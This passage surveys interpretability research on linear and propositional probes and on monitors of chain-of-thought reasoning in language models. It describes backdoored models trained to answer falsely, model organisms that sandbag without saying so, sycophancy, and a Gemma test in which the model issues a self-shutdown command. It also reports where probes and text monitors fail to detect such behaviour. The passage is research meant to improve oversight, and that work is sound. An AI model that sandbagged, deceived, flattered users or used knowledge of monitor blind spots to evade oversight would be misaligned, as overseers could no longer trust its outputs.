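For the grammatical role of a word, which has 41 classes, the procedure deleted as many as 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, so little information of any kind could survive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and compared the procedure with methods that delete less. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the one from the average activation of that class to the average of all the others. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each method's deletions. Without any deletion, it was right 94.1% of the time.

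| Deleted property | Repeated deletion | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions the probes had found, so the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection does give such evidence. It deleted only 12 to 45 directions, and deleting the same number of random ones had almost no effect. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a property, led to the same conclusion. BERT does use parts of speech, but the gentler deletion of the detailed ones causes a drop of 29 points instead of 80, so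 most of the original damage must have come from losing other information.

No choice of method fully prevents a probe from picking up features other than the concept it is trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructs a setting as favourable as possible to learning the concept alone, and the trained probe still gives some weight to other features. Deleting the probe's direction from the model's representations therefore also deletes part of those features.

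#### Deleting too little

Many studies delete only the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a small example why this is not enough. Suppose an activation stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry without any loss. The model's performance drops sharply if the later layers use the first entry and does not change if they use the second. The fact remains in the activation either way, so the result does not show whether the model needs it.

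Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on formal tasks. In one task, Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd. After Jiang deleted one direction, newly trained probes regained their accuracy in every case checked. On Parity and a second task about combining permutations, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that they hardly used the information the probes read. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and found that the models did depend on this information. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with less than 4% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

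The one exception was a Parity run with Mamba, a type of language model without attention. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, with chance at 50%, but the model's performance did not change. This is the clearest case in the study of a model that did not need the information a probe could read at that layer. Jiang's largest deletion tests of this kind were on models with 130 and 160 million parameters, where the procedure usually deleted as many directions as it was allowed before the probes fell to chance.

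*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (2024). The researchers gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model makes some use of that direction. By Jiang's argument, the unchanged answers do not show that the model could answer without the information.

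Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to test which parts of the probe's direction matter. Deleting the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped only 6.1% of answers. They also trained a method that selects features by how active they are as well as how well they line up with the probe. Deleting 16 features chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as deleting the whole direction, and only three of them were also in the first group. A feature can line up well with a probe and still be inactive on most inputs, so the features nearest to a probe's direction are a poor guide to what drives the model's answers, even when the direction as a whole has an effect.

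Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 features that were prominent both in the probe and in a ranking of those that most affect the model's answer. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Removing part of the "truth" signal made the model less inclined to answer "True", rather than more honest or more deceptive in general.

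In another recent test, deletion had almost no effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe on the language model Minerva-7B that recognises false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Deleting the direction the probe reads changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than a control deletion for an unrelated token. The paper concludes that the probe captures a genuine representation but not the mechanism behind the false output. The second claim is sound if it means only that this direction is the wrong place to intervene. To show that the model doesn't need the information, one would have to train a new probe after the deletion and find that it also fails to recognise false premises.

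If deleting the directions a probe uses to detect a property harms the model's performance more than deleting random directions does, that is evidence that later layers rely on something in those directions. It is evidence that they rely on the property itself only if the deletion removed little else. A deletion with no effect suggests that the model doesn't use the property, but only if a newly trained linear probe can no longer recover it. Even then, the model may store the property in a non-linear form or at other layers and tokens.

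### Removing the clues in the text

Tests with random labels or deletion don't show whether a probe detects a concept or just the wording that goes with it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this for probes that detect malicious requests. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation in models from 4 to 72 billion parameters, each time with one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two sets but fell sharply on other sets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 99.4% on its own data but recognised only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a widely used collection. It classified 94.6% of harmless prompts from other sets correctly, but only because it labelled nearly all prompts from other sets as harmless.

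A classifier that counts words and short phrases, without any language model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original data. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the original pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

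A probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would show the same recovery after rephrasing, so the recovery does not show that the probes detected that the prompts were harmless. Either way, the phrasing of a prompt affected the probes' output more than its content did.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes failed because of what they had learned to detect.

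Other probes have failed similar tests. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words from prompts reduced the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. As with some of Kumar's deception probes, a score this far below chance means the ranking was reversed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes responded mostly to the structured format of test questions and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

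Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, a broader claim than their experiments support. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so any difference in style between the two predicted the label perfectly. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on many datasets at once and tested each probe on a dataset excluded from its training. On HarmBench, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues had measured accuracies of 7.5% and 29% with a model of the same size and generation. The figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a cut-off, but varied training data clearly allow a probe to rely on more than a few stock phrases.

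David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, improved the result further by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt and reading the activation at its end. They asked the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign, which raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.91. Asking it to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well. Averaged over nine datasets, the gain on Llama was 3.8 points with "malicious" and "benign" and 3.6 with "A" and "B". Asking the model to classify seems to organise its activations in a way that transfers better to new data, whatever the classes are called. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

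*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes on three behaviours that, unlike a malicious request, may leave no clear trace in the text: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In the usual evaluations, the text often reveals the behaviour. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to. Researchers who evaluate output monitors routinely filter out such passages, but those who evaluate probes often have not. In this study, filtering them out lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

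Filtering out the activations of a revealing passage may not remove the passage's influence on later tokens, just as the instruction to lie still affected what the Apollo deception probe read. The study therefore also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known trait. These showed the target behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, the probes scored 0.58 on the model organisms, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.89.

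The fall in these scores shows that the probes had relied on evidence that a reader could have found in the text. Language models that describe activations in words may rely on such evidence too. The activations may still contain other signs of sandbagging or bias. If a probe can score highly by detecting an instruction, training puts little pressure on it to detect a fainter signal, but different training data might make it do so. The model organisms may also differ from a model that picks up the same behaviour in ordinary training, where no one has tried to stop the model from putting it into words.

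## Reading who did what: probes combined into statements

Probes that detect concepts one at a time do not show how those concepts are related. Suppose a researcher has probes for "Alice", "Bob", "nurse" and "cook". All four fire on "Alice is a nurse and Bob is a cook", and all four also fire on "Alice is a cook and Bob is a nurse", so the researcher cannot tell from them who has which job. Keeping track of such pairings is known as the binding problem.

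A list of three names and three jobs fits six one-to-one pairings, and a list of ten of each fits more than 3.6 million. A separate probe for each statement, such as "Alice is a nurse", would take 100 labels even with only ten names and ten jobs. Pairing each job with the nearest name doesn't work either, because in "Alice and Bob are a nurse and a cook respectively", the name nearest to "nurse" is Bob, but Alice is the nurse.

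### How a model marks which words belong together

Language models can answer questions about such sentences, so they must keep track of the pairs somehow. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. The activation of each word is then roughly a sum of two vectors:

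h(Alice) = vector for "Alice" + name tag 1
h(nurse) = vector for "nurse" + job tag 1

Bob and "cook" carry tag 2. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the job whose tag matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by steering. They subtracted the activation of the first name from that of the second in 200 texts with different names and averaged the results. Averaging largely cancels out the vectors for the names and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first name's activation made the model answer as if that name belonged to the second pair.

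### From activations to statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used these tags to combine separate detections into statements. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts drew on 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods.

The method begins with one probe per category. The country probe has a direction for each of the 16 countries, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe scores each country by the dot product of the activation and that country's direction. It returns the country with the highest score, or nothing if no score exceeds a threshold.

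The researchers then looked for the part of activation space that holds the tags. They could have fitted a similarity measure to labelled pairs, but it would have covered only the tags in those examples. Instead they used the model's own answers. They gave it texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in" and moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess between the two countries. Next they considered small changes: x added to John's activation and y to Spain's, with the opposite changes for Mary and Singapore. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct country. Without any change it is 0.5, and it rises only if x and y act as matching tags. The second derivative

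H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

therefore records, for every pair of directions, how strongly they bind a name to a country. The 50 strongest dimensions of H, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. Two activations count as similar if their components in this subspace match.

A lookup combines the two parts. For each country, job or food that the probes find, it selects the name with the most similar activation. If the activation for "Italy" matches Carol's better than Samuel's, the output is LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The category determines the relation, so a country always yields LivesIn, a job WorksAs and a food LikesToEat.

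These categories allow 60 × 71 = 4,260 different statements. The method covers them with 131 word directions and one shared subspace.

### Accuracy on stories and translations

Each test text described two people by country, job and food, which makes six statements. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences. For harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the sentences as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The researchers also asked Tulu directly about each fact, limiting its answers to the same lists of words.

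They scored both methods by the share of texts with all six statements right and by overlap. Overlap is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the answer key combined. A method that finds every word but attaches half of them to the wrong person gets three correct statements out of nine distinct ones, an overlap of 0.33.

| Text | All six right, probes | All six right, asking the model | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking the model |
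|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer falsely | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The binding subspace is essential. When the researchers replaced it with 50 random dimensions, the overlap on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33, which is the score for finding the words without knowing whom they describe.

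On harder texts, many of the errors came from the category probes. In Spanish, the food probe found the right set of foods in 58% of texts, and the job probe found the right jobs in 74%. If the four probes erred independently, all four would be right in about 35% of texts, not far above the 26% the full method achieved.

Word order also caused errors. In one test, the text introduced Alice and Bob and then described "the latter" before "the former". All the statements were correct in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for random pairing. The subspace seems to encode the order of the words as well as who belongs with what. The model may have the same weakness, because on a differently worded text in this order it often gave "Alice" as the name of both people. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third.

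### Correct statements behind false answers

The last three rows of the table are the main evidence for using the method as a monitor. An instruction to answer the opposite ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the decoded statements. Feng and colleagues also planted a backdoor by training the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The model then got every fact wrong, but the decoded statements still had an overlap of 0.68 with the truth. They conclude that a model can represent its input faithfully even when its output is false.

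That conclusion is sound for these tests, but the backdoor result is less surprising than it looks. The questions came after the passage, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model computed the passage's activations before it processed any question it could answer falsely. Every decoded fact was also in the passage, so another language model could have listed the facts by reading it.

A mismatch between the statements and the answer shows that something went wrong after the model read the text, but not what, because neither the injected instruction nor the backdoor fits any of the four categories.

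The statements can also fail because of gender bias. In one test, the text specified the sex of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers and the binding measure were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, although the measure was much less biased. Some of the bias apparently enters when the model binds the words, so a probe that reads the binding picks it up too.

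### Later work on binding

Researchers have since found that binding is more complicated than a single set of tags. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On the usual account, a model finds the answer by the pair's place in the list. To test this, they asked what Tim loves, but replaced the last token's activation with one from a prompt that asked about Ann, who came second in that list and loved pie. The model should answer "jam" if the activation carries a place in the list, "ale" if it carries Ann's name, and "pie" if it points directly to the answer.

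The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on place for the first and last groups, but place accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. Feng and colleagues derived their subspace from texts with two people, so it may miss much of what a model uses in longer texts.

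*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether one activation can hold facts about several people. Qwen3-32B was given descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. The probe consisted of four linear classifiers and a learned rule for choosing between them. One classifier specialised in the character the text was describing, and another in the character before. These two classifiers read almost unrelated directions, so the model represents "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" quite differently.

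The record of the previous character helped the model answer who came after Alice in the list. For the question "Is anyone in the story tall?", the model used only the record on each character's own tokens, although a linear probe could also read the answer from the other record. Probes may therefore correctly decode a statement from a copy of the information that the model does not use when it answers.

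Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that force two facts onto one token, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." Most models they tried, including GPT-4o, handled these poorly, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Newer models may bind words in ways Bogdan and Lindsey did not find in these experiments.

Facts that change are also difficult to read with probes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested probes on texts in which objects move between boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the final token's activation did not consistently encode the overall state of the boxes. A monitor that relies on finding all the current facts in one place could therefore fail even if the model answers correctly.

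### Relations fixed in advance

Propositional probes combine words in new ways, but someone must choose the words and relations first. Given the sentence "Carol hates apples", the food probe detects the apples and the lookup links them to Carol, but no part of the method uses the verb. Because the category determines the relation, the result would presumably be LikesToEat(Carol, apples).

Relations between two people are harder still, because the lookup attaches countries, jobs and foods to names, but never one name to another. Comparing the names directly could not distinguish "Alice deceived Bob" from "Bob deceived Alice", because similarity is the same in both directions. Feng and colleagues leave the representation of such roles to future work. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe also has a fixed vocabulary, of 15 traits.

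### Properties with more than one direction

A single concept can also be too complex for one direction to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and looked for groups whose activations could be split neither into independent parts nor into parts that never occur together.

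To read the circle, they trained a linear map with two outputs instead of one. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday day 6, the target for day k is the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The map is still linear, since each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Engels and colleagues therefore call the feature linear, meaning that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace rather than along a single direction.

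An ordinary linear probe can still detect any one day. If its weights point towards Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A cut-off of 0.8 isolates Monday, but the score cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Seven probes, one per day, would give seven unrelated labels, from which an engineer could not learn that moving two days ahead means rotating the circle by about 103 degrees.

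That turn matters if the model uses the circle to calculate. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation's point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but got 8 of 49 right, about as many as by guessing. Finding the shape in a model therefore does not show that the model can calculate with it.

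Newer work questions whether positions between the days on the circle have any meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by at most about a minute, whereas a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

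Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre instead of along the circle, so a Monday probe's raw score would fall as the text became more ambiguous. Seven linear probes therefore capture more of the model's representation of weekdays than the circle first suggested, though they still miss the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues also cite work in which Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition, without using the circle. Their own tests cover only weekdays, and properties that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

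### The case for compositional explanations

In December 2025, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the work on propositional probes, argued that practical interpretability gives too little weight to compositionality, the way a network builds complex representations from simpler parts. By practical interpretability he means research that starts from measurable safety problems. He values its focus on real behaviour, but thinks an efficient explanation must use how the parts combine. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer entire networks take this structure seriously, but he considers their approach very indirect and perhaps impossible.

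Propositional probes support his point about efficiency, since one binding subspace replaced thousands of separate statement probes. But finding the structure by hand took a lot of work. Feng and colleagues needed a theory of binding, a purpose-built algorithm and four closed word lists to decode three relations, and later experiments found mechanisms that weren't in the theory. Google's Gemini probes were useful without any of this for a task such as flagging requests for cyberattacks, but compositional structure matters more when an engineer wants to know who asked for what.

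Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant to find the structure, using tasks that require knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. People would need to be able to inspect what the assistant has learned. His group's first such system, Predictive Concept Decoders, passes its information through a list of concepts. He suggests that logical formulas could replace the list, which would let the assistant state which job belongs to Alice and which to Bob.

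## Nine questions about reasoning traces: probes against other methods

A probe that relies on evidence in the text adds little if someone can read the text. Many current models make this easier by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Reading the trace is one of researchers' best safety checks, so probes are most useful where reading it is not enough.

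*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced nine tasks for such cases. An earlier workshop version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, had five. Ivanova and colleagues favoured tasks on which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model prompted to read the trace, did poorly on unfamiliar data, so the results can't show how often probes beat a language model in general. They concede that most of their tasks don't resemble real deployments, largely because language models already handle the realistic ones well.

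### What the tasks ask

Three tasks require predicting what a model will do next:

- whether Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is about to stop reasoning
- whether Google's Gemma 3 27B will issue a command that shuts it down
- whether a given trace will make Qwen report more or less confidence than usual when the user later asks how sure it is

Two tasks add an opinion to the prompt. In one, the user states their own opinion before asking for Qwen's judgement. In the other, the user reports what a Stanford professor thinks. The classifier has to tell from a single trace whether Qwen would have given the same answer without the added opinion.

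Two more tasks concern the distribution of a model's responses. If Qwen gets the same question 200 times, its answers and the length of its reasoning vary. The classifier sees one trace and must decide, in one task, whether it leads to the common answer or a rare one and, in the other, whether it is longer or shorter than Qwen's average for that question.

The remaining two tasks fit none of these groups. One is to estimate how undecided Qwen is partway through its reasoning, and the other is to choose which sentences to keep when shortening a trace.

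### From transcripts to labels

A single run is a poor basis for a label because a language model picks its words partly at random. Ivanova and colleagues therefore run the model many times on the same input and base the label on all the outcomes.

In the end-of-reasoning task, the classifier must predict whether Qwen's reasoning will end within 100 tokens. The task relies on Qwen's tendency to reach an answer, express doubt about it and check again. On a problem about ice-cream orders, Qwen checked its answer 13 times before it stopped, and the answer never changed. The classifier receives a trace cut off just before Qwen states an answer, so every example looks as if it might be about to end.

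To label a test example, the researchers let Qwen continue the trace 50 times. The label is "yes" if the reasoning ends after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 of the continuations. It is "no" if the reasoning runs for more than 200 tokens or does not end in at least 45 of them. They discard all other examples. Since longer traces are more likely to be near their end, they also balance "yes" and "no" examples of similar length. The test set has only 58 examples. Labelling the 46,160 training examples takes less compute, because each label is based on how far the cut was from the end of the reasoning in a single run.

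For the sycophancy task, Qwen judges posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It judges each post 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times after the user gives an opinion. The switch rate is the increase in agreement with that opinion.

Suppose Qwen blames a post's author in 4 of 50 runs with a neutral prompt, and in 30 of 50 runs after the user has blamed the author. Agreement rises from 8% to 60%, a switch rate of 52 points. The researchers require a switch rate above 30% and agreement below 15% under the neutral prompt, so the 30 runs in which Qwen agrees with the user count as sycophantic. If a post's switch rate is below 5%, runs in which Qwen gives its usual answer count as non-sycophantic. This rule also seems to include runs in which Qwen contradicts the user, which are easy to recognise.

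These labels do not show that the opinion changed the answer in any particular run. In the example, the model would probably have blamed the author anyway in about four of the 30 runs, and nobody can tell which four. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scoring for this, but the labels of individual runs remain uncertain.

### Methods and scores

The study compares three kinds of probe. A linear probe classifies the last token's activation, an attention probe uses activations from the whole trace, and an SAE probe is a linear classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder. The fourth trained method, TF-IDF, is a linear classifier on word counts rather than activations. The counts give more weight to words that are rare in other traces.

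The monitor is GPT-5.2. It receives a description of the task, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot). In some versions it answers yes or no, and in others it gives a score from 0 to 100.

Besides AUROC, Ivanova and colleagues report

g-mean² = share of positives recognised × share of negatives recognised

A classifier that recognises 80% of the positives and 70% of the negatives scores 0.56. Tossing a coin scores 0.25 on average, and always answering "yes" scores 0. A badly placed cut-off can therefore bring the score below chance even when the AUROC is high.

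"Out of distribution" has two meanings in this study. For the end of reasoning and Gemma's shutdown command, the test questions are always mathematical and logical puzzles, and the out-of-distribution probes train on other material, including chemistry questions and ethical dilemmas. For the other tasks in the table, the training data stay the same and the test questions change, for instance from Reddit disputes to questions about whether a comment is sarcastic. The table omits the task of shortening a trace, and the researchers trained no probes for it.

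| Task | Probes against GPT-5.2, in distribution | Probes against GPT-5.2, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| End of reasoning | Probes win | Probes win |
| Gemma's shutdown command | Linear and SAE probes win on g-mean², tie on AUROC | Linear and SAE probes win on g-mean², tie on AUROC |
| Confidence when asked later | Probes lead, but no method exceeds 0.48 | All near chance or below, probes lowest |
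| Sycophancy | Tie (linear probe 0.809, few-shot monitor 0.825) | Both near chance |
| Professor's hint | GPT-5.2 wins (0.77, linear probe 0.66) | Attention probe wins (0.67) |
| Common or rare answer | GPT-5.2 leads | Most methods near chance |
| Unusual length | GPT-5.2 leads, attention probe about level | GPT-5.2 leads, attention probe about level |
| How undecided the model is | Attention probe wins, linear probe fails | All fail |

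### Where probes win

The probes' clearest success was predicting when reasoning was about to end. After training, all three kinds of probe had AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar material. With 58 test examples, these figures could be off by about 0.08 in either direction, but the monitors did far worse. Out of distribution, the monitors that gave scores predicted that 93% of the traces were about to end, when only half were. The few-shot monitor that answered yes or no said "yes" every time. Even in distribution, the monitors' scores had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.62, so cut-offs were not the only problem. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts and allow that a better prompt or another model might succeed.

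In the shutdown task, Gemma's prompt includes a command it can use to delete itself if it gets frustrated. The user keeps rejecting its answers. In one conversation about the holes in a sliced bagel, Gemma issued the command in its sixteenth reply. The linear and SAE probes had much higher g-mean² than any method that read only the text. But the monitors that gave scores had AUROCs similar to the probes', so they ranked the conversations about as well, and their lower g-mean² was due to their cut-offs.

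The professor's hint always points to the correct answer. In an early version, the hint could be wrong, and monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether Qwen had answered correctly. With correct hints, GPT-5.2 still scored highest in distribution. On questions about physical common sense, the zero-shot monitor fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and TF-IDF from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. These test runs came from only 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the rise.

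### Where probes tie or fail

On sycophancy, the linear probe and the best monitor did equally well on Reddit disputes, and both dropped to about chance on sarcasm. Their AUROCs fell less, which again suggests that the cut-offs transferred poorly. The larger problem is that a baseline using only Qwen's uncertainty along the trace reached an AUROC of 0.83 out of distribution, about as good as the best methods. The user's opinion may sway Qwen's answer when Qwen is unsure, without any distinctly sycophantic reasoning for a probe to find.

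No method could predict Qwen's later confidence. When the user asks how sure it is, Qwen's context includes its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. A classifier given only the reasoning must first predict the answer and then the effect of that answer on Qwen's confidence. The classifier had just 286 training examples, all ethical dilemmas, and the out-of-distribution test used mathematical puzzles.

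Probes also did badly at recognising rare answers. TF-IDF kept 98% of its score on new questions, but both scores (0.246 and 0.241) were about chance. The task may be impossible. When asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, Qwen says yes in 77% of runs, but a run that ends in "no" need not contain any sign that most others end in "yes". The length task raises the same doubt, although GPT-5.2 did better there. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that a language model can estimate how long a reasonable trace for the question would be and compare the given trace with that estimate.

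To measure how undecided Qwen is, the researchers interrupt it after a sentence, add "So, the answer is:" and read off the probabilities p₁ to p₄ of the four answer options. They then compute the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

This is 0 if Qwen is certain and 1.39 if all four options are equally likely. The score for this task is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On in-distribution data, the attention probe reached 0.42, the zero-shot monitor 0.25 and TF-IDF 0.15, while the linear probe scored below zero.

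On four new datasets, every method had a negative median R², with medians of −0.88 for the attention probe and −1.64 for the zero-shot monitor. Average entropy ranged from 0.03 on reading comprehension to 0.45 on logic problems. A probe trained on harder questions may correctly rank moments by certainty but predict values that are much too high throughout, which R² penalises heavily. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the failure and recommend methods that predict relative confidence.

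### Activations or training data

Ivanova and colleagues report that methods other than prompted language models did best on six of the nine tasks. This does not show that activations contain more information than the text, because the probes learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. TF-IDF had the same training examples as the probes but used only words, and it also scored higher on average out of distribution than every monitor. At the end of reasoning, TF-IDF also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so at least part of the signal was in the text and GPT-5.2 failed to use it.

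Comparing probes with TF-IDF is fairer, since both learn from the same labels. Probes were better than TF-IDF at predicting Gemma's shutdown command, at estimating Qwen's uncertainty in distribution, and at detecting the professor's influence on new questions. On sycophancy, TF-IDF's performance fell less than the probes' when the questions changed. Activations seem to help on some tasks, although a stronger text classifier trained on the same data might match the probes.

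*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), a later version of the testbed, adds human reviewers and an agent, which is a language model that can use interpretability tools. The reviewers and the language model monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. Trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each came first on different tasks. An ensemble of all the methods, selected on in-distribution results and tested out of distribution, beat the reviewers on six of seven tasks, though this is a low bar given how often the reviewers scored no better than chance.

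### Natural language readers on the same tasks

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of natural language reader, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles trained specifically on tasks from the testbed matched linear probes quite consistently but never did significantly better, even though an oracle can answer in sentences while a probe only computes a weighted sum.

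The oracle's wider range of expression has therefore not made it more accurate so far than a linear probe on a fixed question with labelled examples. The probe gets the same result with a few thousand weights, whereas the oracle is an entire language model. Bauer and colleagues now advise developers of oracles to aim to match probes.

They report the tie as a general observation, without scores for each task, and do not say whether it holds out of distribution. The tie's meaning depends on the task. An oracle has little room to improve on linear probes that already have AUROCs above 0.90, and an oracle that matches probes at chance has failed too. On the uncertainty task, the attention probe did far better than the linear one, so an oracle that only equalled the linear probe would have missed information that the attention probe could extract.

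Training an oracle on yes-or-no labels also makes little use of its vocabulary, because it is rewarded only for one correct word, and a probe can give the same answer with one number. Bauer and colleagues think oracles are best suited to complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model went back on a step in its reasoning. In one early comparison, they also trained a model on the text instead of the activations, with the same objective, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not regard this as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would have no advantage as monitors over a model that reads the text, though they could still show whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information.

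### Does a correct prediction explain the behaviour?

A probe's correct prediction that Qwen will stop after its thirteenth check does not explain why the first twelve were not enough. For Gemma, a high probe score could reflect the distress in its replies or something else that makes the command more likely. Ivanova and colleagues did not delete or add the probes' directions, so their results also do not show whether the models use the information the probes detect.

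The two intervention tasks come closer to an explanation, because their positive labels identify the user's opinion or the professor's hint as a cause. But the experimenters found that cause by running Qwen with and without the intervention. The classifier only has to recognise traces from questions on which Qwen is easily swayed, and on the sycophancy task Qwen's uncertainty is nearly enough to identify them.

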